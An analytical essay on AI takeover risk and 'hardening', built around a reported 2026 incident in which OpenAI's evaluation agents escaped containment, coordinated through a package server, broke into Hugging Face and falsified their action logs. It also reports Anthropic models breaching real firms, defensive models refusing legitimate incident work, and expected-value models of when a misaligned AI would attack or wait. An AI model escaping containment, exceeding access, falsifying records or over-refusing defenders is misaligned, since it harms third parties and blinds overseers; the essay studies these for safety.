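In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model could hack. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and never meant to release it. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, but the agents rarely gave up.

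OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them left messages for each other on a server intended to supply them with software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

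Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, as Hugging Face had thought. The agents could already work out the hidden codes, but they believed OpenAI would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scoring program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but nobody accepted it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to concern hacking tests.

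The damage was small partly because the agents had limited aims, even though they had enough access to do much more harm. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents only asked the cloud service to simulate destructive commands, not to carry them out.

#### How Hugging Face noticed

The agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday, July 11. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Their last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access.

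Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives AI much of the credit for detecting the attack. The company uses language models to sort through security alerts, and connecting several of them revealed the break-in. But that connection came late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody treated them as urgent enough or put them together at the time. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

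Hugging Face's staff may not deserve all the credit for ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' test runs stopped early on July 12, for reasons they couldn't establish, and that activity then wound down. If those runs had continued, Hugging Face might have faced several hundred more agents on Sunday and Monday.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had many more chances to notice its agents' misbehavior. On May 8, an agent in a training run needed files it couldn't download for a task, so it tried to break into the software server to get them. Other agents soon began leaving notes on the server. On May 26, agents used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw both the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

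On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on duty traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. The agents had gained administrator access the day before and kept it for more than a week. OpenAI took the server offline only after the agents overloaded it on July 4. The leaders who handled the overload didn't know how important the messages were.

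Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and it found Hugging Face passwords among their files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords, Hugging Face had already done so because its attacker had used them. OpenAI then realized that the attacker was its own AI.

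That was July 20, eight weeks after the agents first reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The June alert is the worse sign for d/acc because detection worked and people still let the test continue.

#### Safeguards that OpenAI had not switched on

OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI used it on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

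This estimate may be somewhat generous, since OpenAI improved the software after studying the attack. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is harmless. Under that rule, the people who saw the June alert would have needed a good reason to let the test continue.

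OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. That might have prevented the attack, because it depended on many agents sharing their discoveries, but a sufficiently capable agent could have carried it out alone.

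Companies remove safeguards in such tests to learn what a model can do, so the attack is weaker evidence about the AI that customers use. But in AI 2027 the danger begins inside the company, with a model the public has never seen.

Shutting the models down took time even after OpenAI wanted to. It stopped the ExploitGym tests soon after it began to investigate, and reported on July 23 that it had shut down everything that used the research model or closely related models. But it then found another version still running, which it stopped on July 29. Earlier agents had also stored code and keys on the server. On July 19, agents using a different unreleased model found these and used them to regain administrator access.

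#### Agents that refused

Some agents saw the messages, recognized that the others were hacking a real company, and refused to take part. A few interfered with the transfer of private data. This is mildly encouraging for people who hope that AIs will check one another. But OpenAI's summary includes no example of an agent that alerted a person, which is what Davidson's informer would have to do.

Some agents gave up their objections easily. One paused because it thought it shouldn't run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a deadline of six minutes, and the first agent treated this as permission. In another case, an agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and a second agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a person.

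The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained some successful falsification, such as one command disguised as another. The changes were small and meant to fool the scoring program rather than the security team. But monitoring depends on accurate records, and a misaligned AI that wanted to avoid shutdown would have a stronger reason to falsify them.

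OpenAI let the investigators read about 1,300 transcripts and spend six days in its offices, but it chose the dates they could study, which left out most of the warnings. They had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI to analyze it, even though they considered the AI often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to have broader access after future incidents, including to the models and their training data.

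### Three break-ins that Anthropic found later

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that 6 of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed had involved real targets, or about one in 23,500. That rate depends heavily on how many of the other runs could reach the internet. Four of the six runs affected the same organization, and the other two affected one organization each.

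*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a setup mistake gave three Claude models access to live systems during tests meant to run on isolated, fictional networks. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models did not have to break out of containment first. Each behaved differently once there was evidence that its target was real.

The earliest break-in was in April. Anthropic started its review and suspended all its hacking tests on July 23, and had found all three incidents by July 24, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic told the affected organizations on July 27. Two of the three had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

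| Target | What the agents reached | Who noticed, and when | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research servers | The internet, then administrator access | OpenAI saw signs in late May but understood them only in July | Repaired the server, restarted the tests, then stopped them two weeks later |
| Hugging Face | 41 servers, private code and passwords | Hugging Face, within two days of the first command | Cut network access and replaced passwords |
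| Three organizations in Anthropic's tests | Live company systems | Anthropic, about three months after the first break-in | Suspended the tests and told the organizations |

These are only the cases that somebody found and made public. Anthropic might not have looked if OpenAI had said nothing, and OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face partly because Hugging Face had spoken up. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. That total doesn't show how common this behavior is, because nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed or how many agents behaved well.

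### Finding the flaws first

Buterin wants developers to find flaws in their code before attackers do, but in this case the AI agents found them first. OpenAI's software server ran Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. On June 26, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in it. OpenAI blocked that route to the internet on July 5 and 6, told JFrog about the flaw, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet a day later. By July 13, they had exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in Artifactory.

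Repairing only the flaw an attacker had just used was not enough. OpenAI has since had its own models search its important systems for other flaws, and it has helped JFrog test the repairs. These repairs fix flaws the agents discovered, and they will protect other companies that install them. If OpenAI or JFrog had given the same models the same amount of time to search before the attack, the models might have found many of these flaws first.

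The agents also took advantage of ordinary carelessness. On July 10, they found 14 working Hugging Face passwords and access keys in a public dataset. One badly configured account at Hugging Face then gave them administrator access to several groups of servers. On July 19, they took over one of OpenAI's machines through a publicly known flaw in Linux. A mathematical proof that a program is secure wouldn't protect a company whose users had published their passwords.

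noze considers these ordinary weaknesses the main lesson. A company may get away with a badly configured account for years if attackers have to look for it by hand. It is much less likely to do so when hundreds of agents can try every door over a weekend. Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 or so actions that Hugging Face reconstructed failed, but the agents could replace a failed approach so quickly that the failures cost them little.

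#### A weaker AI for the defenders

After the attack, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to analyze the records. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The attackers' models had no such restrictions.

Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. GLM-5.2 was worse at hacking than the best closed models, but it helped the company reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. The agents had disguised much of their data. With GLM-5.2's help, Hugging Face worked out the disguise and recovered about four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the records had found.

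This is some of the best evidence for Buterin's hope that people can defend themselves with an AI weaker than the attacker's. But understanding an attack that is over is easier than stopping one in progress, because investigators can take their time and the attacker can no longer respond.

The risk of refusal also complicates the argument that closed models give defenders a head start, since a head start is of little use to a hospital if the best model refuses to help during an emergency. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. AI companies could also approve trusted defenders in advance, although an attacker who stole a defender's account would then get the same help.

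### Making owners of hijacked equipment pay

Some of the weaknesses that helped the agents would have been easy to fix. Buterin has proposed discouraging this kind of neglect by holding people liable when an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

The Hugging Face attack shows why owners might not have enough reason to secure their systems now. The agents ran much of the attack from a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone on the internet. The customer would have had to spend time and money to secure the program, while Hugging Face would have received much of the benefit.

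Buterin's rule might not have changed the customer's mind, though, because it applies only to catastrophes, and the customer couldn't pay more than it had. If leaving a program unsecured adds a one-in-a-million annual chance of a catastrophe, an owner with $1 million would expect to lose only $1 a year, far less than the $500 a year that securing it might cost.

A smaller penalty for every hijacking would work better in this example. If the program had a 2 percent chance each year of being hijacked for any purpose, a $50,000 fine would cost the owner $1,000 a year on average, and spending $500 on security would make sense. Larger companies might respond to Buterin's version, and insurers could refuse to cover customers who ignored basic precautions.

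Liability could also discourage people from reporting attacks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly within three days of the last recorded action, which helped OpenAI work out what its agents had done. If Hugging Face had faced a large bill for letting an AI take over its servers, its lawyers might have advised it to say as little as possible. Companies might even avoid looking for break-ins. A law could counter this by reducing the penalty for anyone who reports an attack quickly.

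It would seem odd to punish the owners of hijacked computers but not the company whose AI hijacked them. Schneier asks why the US hasn't charged OpenAI under its main anti-hacking law. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that also escaped its creator's control. One of his readers replied that prosecutors could prove intent in the Morris case, while OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness, which the law wasn't written to cover. Making developers liable would fill that gap and put pressure on the people best able to stop a test.

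### What keeping pace would look like

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. If more attacks like it follow, defenders will have to speed up at least as quickly as the agents do. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first command to administrator-level access, and Hugging Face took nearly two days to cut them off. If the agents' time halved every four months, after a year they would need about an hour and 40 minutes, and Hugging Face would have to respond more than 20 times as fast as it did in July to stop them before they gained that access.

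Other signs of progress would include organizations discovering break-ins themselves instead of hearing about them from an AI company three months later. Developers would find most serious flaws before agents exploited them, and customers would install the fixes within days. Somebody would stop a test when a monitoring tool raised an alert like the one on June 27.

Instead of waiting for real attacks, AI companies could also let their strongest unreleased models attack a copy of a hospital's network while the hospital's own staff and AIs tried to stop them. This would show who usually wins, whereas an attack on an undefended network shows only what the agents can do. Repeating the exercise with each new model would show whether the defenders were falling behind.

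These incidents tested only one of Buterin's main routes of attack, hacking. A good record against disease would require filters and sensors in nearly every building before an engineered outbreak, since even 95 percent coverage would not stop a germ as contagious as measles. Researchers could test defenses against persuasion by having an AI try to talk volunteers into a bad decision and giving half of them an assistant that checks the AI's claims. The assistant would have to keep working as the persuading AI improved.

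Yudkowsky's challenge sets a higher standard, because the defense must already be in use early enough to protect the first would-be victim. Such successes would be easy to miss, since technical reports rarely cover attacks by agents that failed. To make them visible, companies would have to publish the attacks they stopped as well as the ones that succeeded.

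## How much time hardening buys

Even if the critics are right that no defense would hold forever against AI that keeps improving, hardening could be worthwhile if it delayed a takeover long enough for people to do something useful. It could do this by raising the capability an AI needs to succeed. It could also make failed attempts more common and easier to notice, and might deter an AI that already holds a good position from attacking.

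### Counting the delay in doublings

Imagine that an AI would have to be 100 times as capable as today's AIs to take over the world as it is now, but 800 times as capable once people had cleaned their air and secured their software. Hardening would have raised the bar eightfold, or by three doublings. In general, if hardening raises the bar by *n* doublings and capability doubles every *D* months, the delay in months is

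*n* × *D*

| Doublings that hardening adds | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 3 | 21 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 6 | 42 months | 24 months | 6 months |

The same filters and software provide seven times as much delay in the left column as in the right. Fast growth also leaves people less time to install them.

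How long hardening delays AI depends on the growth rate when AI gets close to the bar, which could be much higher than today's. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the last. Three doublings would then take seven months, and even a hundred would take less than eight. Real growth would run into physical limits, but during a period like this most hardening would add almost no delay. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that there is more room to develop and deploy defenses if superintelligence arrives later.

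Nobody knows what *n* is. One difficulty is that the capability an AI needs to take over depends on its easiest route of attack. Suppose an AI could take over by hacking at 16 times today's capability, with a disease at 32 times, or by persuasion at 64 times. If security engineers raise the requirement for hacking from 16 to 256, that adds four doublings to the hacking route. But the AI can still use a disease at 32, so the capability it needs rises by only one doubling. If biologists also raise the requirement for disease to 256, the AI can still use persuasion at 64. The two projects together add seven doublings to the individual routes, but only two to the capability needed for takeover.

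People could estimate *n* for hacking by having several generations of AI attack both an ordinary network and a hardened copy. If an AI that can handle four-hour tasks breaks into the ordinary network half the time, and only an AI that can handle 32-hour tasks does as well against the hardened copy, then hardening was worth three doublings in task length. Applying this result to an AI far more capable than any tested would be risky.

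Researchers have begun to develop broader measures. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) tries to measure the capacities that help a society cope with shocks from advanced AI. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends this to what companies do about the risks of AI agents, and points out that companies also make society more vulnerable when their products spread widely. Such measures could show where a country is unprepared, but turning them into a number of doublings would require tests against AIs of different abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested".

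### Can hardening keep up?

People can keep hardening the world as AI improves. If they doubled the capability needed for a takeover every time AI capability doubled, AI would never reach that level. With capability doubling every four months, they would have to make a takeover twice as hard every four months.

People probably couldn't keep this up without AI. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the other, people use AI that has been safe so far to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable AI. He wants to put as much AI labor as possible into the second loop. AIs could prove that software is secure, watch for rogue AIs and detect manipulation. Ordinary AIs competing in the economy would also help a little by leaving a rogue AI fewer easy ways to make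 money.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to improve safety enormously but can't yet disempower humanity. Hardening would widen this range. In the example at the start, suppose AIs become good enough for major alignment research at 50 times today's capability. Hardening would then extend the sweet spot from one doubling (50 to 100 times) to four (50 to 800 times). At four months per doubling, people would have 16 months to use these AIs instead of four.

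If AIs became that useful only at 200 times today's capability, there would be no sweet spot without hardening. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. He also worries that AI may pass through the sweet spot too quickly, that people may be unable to get good safety work out of the AIs, and that AIs may learn to speed up AI development long before they can help much with safety.

Institutions could be even slower than researchers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) describes adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, puts it into practice and measures the result. It notes that governments took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers. Even during a one-year cycle, AI would become about 3 times as capable if its capability doubled every seven months, 8 times if it doubled every four months,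 and about 4,000 times if it doubled every month.

### Adaptation buffers

Defenders get more warning when the danger is misuse. The best AI keeps getting more expensive to train, but matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, according to an estimate Bernardi and colleagues cite, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

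Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that governments can't keep a dangerous ability away from terrorists indefinitely. She asks readers to imagine that making a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

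Toner would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a leading AI gains a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. Governments could spend the buffer training power grid operators, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. They could also lengthen it by delaying the release of open models or getting better at forecasting which abilities are coming. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

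Open models now trail closed ones by several months. That buffer is long enough to fix a lot of software but not to refit a country's buildings. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, calls the present "a narrow window" for preparing while threats are still limited.

Toner says her argument isn't about AI takeover, where she is much less confident that adaptation would work. A terrorist has to wait for a dangerous ability to spread, but if the leading AI is the attacker, it has the ability first. The buffer would then have to come entirely from forecasting.

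### Failed attempts

An attack that fails can warn people, but only if they notice it. Suppose an AI keeps trying to take over until it either succeeds or gets caught. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and a probability *f* of failing in a way that people notice, the chance that they get a warning before the AI succeeds is

*f* / (*f* + *p*)

Without hardening, *p* might be 50 percent and *f* 20 percent, so the chance of a timely warning would be only 29 percent. If hardening cut *p* to 10 percent and raised *f* to 45 percent, the chance would rise to 82 percent. But if *p* fell to 10 percent and most failures went unnoticed, so that *f* was also 10 percent, the chance would be only 50 percent. Alarms and good records that help people notice failures can therefore matter as much as locks.

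This calculation assumes the AI is willing to try at poor odds. A patient AI wouldn't try, so most warnings would probably come from AIs that were reckless or about to be replaced. People would also have to respond well to the warnings, unlike the OpenAI staff who saw the June 2026 alert and let the test continue.

Responding would be difficult even if everyone took the warning seriously. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containing a rogue AI from getting rid of it. The AI might leave inactive copies on many devices and start again once people restored their networks. He recommends using the lessons from each incident to prepare for the next.

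### When would an AI hold back?

Buterin argued in his reply to AI 2027 that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that was already powerful. Whether the AI would be deterred depends on what else it could do.

Suppose a misaligned AI can attack now, wait a year and then attack, or cooperate by revealing its aims and accepting human control in return for a modest reward. Taking over is worth 100 to it, cooperating is worth 20, and being shut down is worth 0. If it waits, there is a 20 percent chance that people discover its aims and shut it down before it attacks. The table shows the expected value of each choice, using invented numbers.

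| Situation | Attack now | Wait a year | Cooperate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little hardening: 90 percent chance of success now, 95 percent in a year | 90 | 76 | 20 | Attack |
| Hardening that the AI will outgrow: 50 percent now, 90 percent in a year | 50 | 72 | 20 | Wait |
| The same, but with a 60 percent chance of discovery during the year | 50 | 36 | 20 | Attack |
| Hardening that nearly keeps up: 10 percent now, 20 percent in a year | 10 | 16 | 20 | Cooperate |

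In the second row, the AI has a 50 percent chance of failure, so it waits a year for better odds instead of giving up. People gain that year but might not know it, because a waiting AI would look just like a harmless one.

In the third row, better detection makes the AI attack sooner. Its chance of taking over falls from 72 percent to 50 percent, but people lose the year they would have had to prepare.

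The AI cooperates only if its chances are poor and will stay poor, and only if it has something to gain by cooperating. The AI in the last row would wait if people offered it nothing.

#### What partial failure costs the AI

An AI that already has a good position has more to lose. Suppose its present position is worth *s* and a partly failed attack would leave it with *v*, where *s* is greater than *v*. It does better by attacking than by staying where it is only if its chance of complete success is greater than

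(*s* − *v*) / (100 − *v*)

Suppose the AI values a successful first strike at 100, being shut down at 0, and its current position at 70. If a failed strike means being shut down, the AI needs more than a 70 percent chance of success to justify striking. If failure instead means a long war that it would probably win, worth 60, it needs only a 25 percent chance. Kokotajlo's prediction that the AI would win a messy war therefore seriously damages Buterin's argument, because surviving the first strike deters the AI much less if the survivors are likely to lose anyway.

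An AI that gains power every month as people hand it more work may be willing not to attack. Deterring it would save lives for a while, but it would keep gaining power unless people used the time to take back some control.

People could make failure worse for the AI by preparing to shut down what it needs to survive. Gruetzemacher lists data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity. He recommends building robots with hardware that stops them from working unless people regularly authorize them, and giving power plants physical shutdown controls that no hacker can bypass. He wants people to be able to regain control, even if with enormous losses, in situations where they otherwise never could.

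A threat to cut off electricity is hard to believe if millions of people would run out of food. Gruetzemacher therefore also wants reserves of food, medicine and backup power, which would make officials more willing to carry out the threat. That seems right, but his framework leaves out how people would detect an attack. An AI that expected to win before anyone noticed would have little reason to fear a shutdown.

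### What people could do with the time

A delay helps some kinds of work more than others. If an AI researcher thought 100 times as fast as a person, it could do 25 years' worth of human thinking about alignment in three months. Human negotiators would still have only three months to agree on a pause, and might spend most of that time arranging inspections.

The 25 years would be useful only if people could trust the AI's research. Some people doubt that AI can safely help with alignment until humans have made major progress on it themselves. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders held in early 2024 that people would first have to enhance human intelligence. If they are right, three months would be almost useless, and hardening would help mainly by giving governments a chance to agree on a much longer halt.

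Carlsmith is more optimistic about automated alignment research, but he still thinks slowing AI down is extremely important. If governments can slow it for only a limited time, he sees an argument for waiting until the sweet spot, when AIs could make much better use of the delay. But he adds that an earlier slowdown might make later ones easier, because governments would have had practice. People might also reasonably doubt a company that promised to race ahead and stop just before disaster.

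People could also use the time for more hardening. Suppose defenses delay a takeover by 12 months, people can double the bar once a year, and each doubling adds four months of delay. Hardening during the first 12 months then adds four months, hardening during those four adds another month and a third, and so on, for a total of 18 months. The last stage of a project may also be the most valuable. For example, raising protection from 90 to 99 percent of people could stop a disease as contagious as measles, while raising it from 50 to 59 percent could not.

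#### A year in wartime mode

Buterin defended the soft pause by arguing that one year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. People work faster in an emergency, but a hundredfold speedup is hard to achieve across a whole project. Suppose a defense program would normally take 100 years, and an emergency makes 90 percent of the work 100 times as fast. The program would still need about 11 years, because the remaining 10 percent, such as waiting through winters to see whether filters reduce illness, would take as long as before. Finishing in about two years would require the same speedup on 99 percent of the work.

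Hardening also doesn't put anyone in wartime mode by itself. If it quietly postpones an attack by a year, people who don't know about the danger will spend that year as they spent the one before. A failed attack could change this. If one occurred halfway through the year and people then worked five times as fast, they would get three years' worth of ordinary work done instead of one. At Buterin's rate, they would get more than 50 years' worth done.

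### False confidence

A government that has spent billions on filters and secure software may feel safer than it is. If hardening gains 12 months but leads officials to delay an agreement on a pause by 18 months, people are six months worse off. Carlsmith lists similar worries about using AI to improve safety: it could make people complacent, give companies an excuse to keep building dangerous AI, and distract from efforts to slow down.

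Hardening may also take money and talent from alignment. A good security engineer could protect a hospital or help a laboratory monitor its AIs, but can't do both full time. Hiring people to install air filters takes less talent from alignment, since few of them would otherwise do alignment research. Politicians' attention may be the scarcest resource, because a government that has just passed a large biosecurity law may not want to start negotiating a treaty on AI.

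Better security could make it harder to stop a dangerous project. Carlsmith mentions proposals for countries to deter one another from racing by threatening to sabotage AI projects with cyberattacks. If every data center were secure against hackers, governments would have to use more violent methods or give up the threat.

Supporters of hardening can reply that it helps against misuse even if no AI tries to take over. Filters would also reduce ordinary disease, and secure software would stop ordinary thieves. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI. They compare it to climate adaptation, which by one estimate receives about 27 percent of climate finance, while most of the rest goes to reducing emissions. *Beyond the Binary* likewise says preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern AI.

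This is a good reason to pay for defenses that protect people from criminals and ordinary disease, but a weaker reason to pay for measures that matter mainly in a takeover, such as robots that stop without human authorization. The danger of false confidence would also remain, and could grow. Each year that filters stopped outbreaks and software resisted criminals, people would trust their defenses more but learn very little about how those defenses would fare against a superintelligence.
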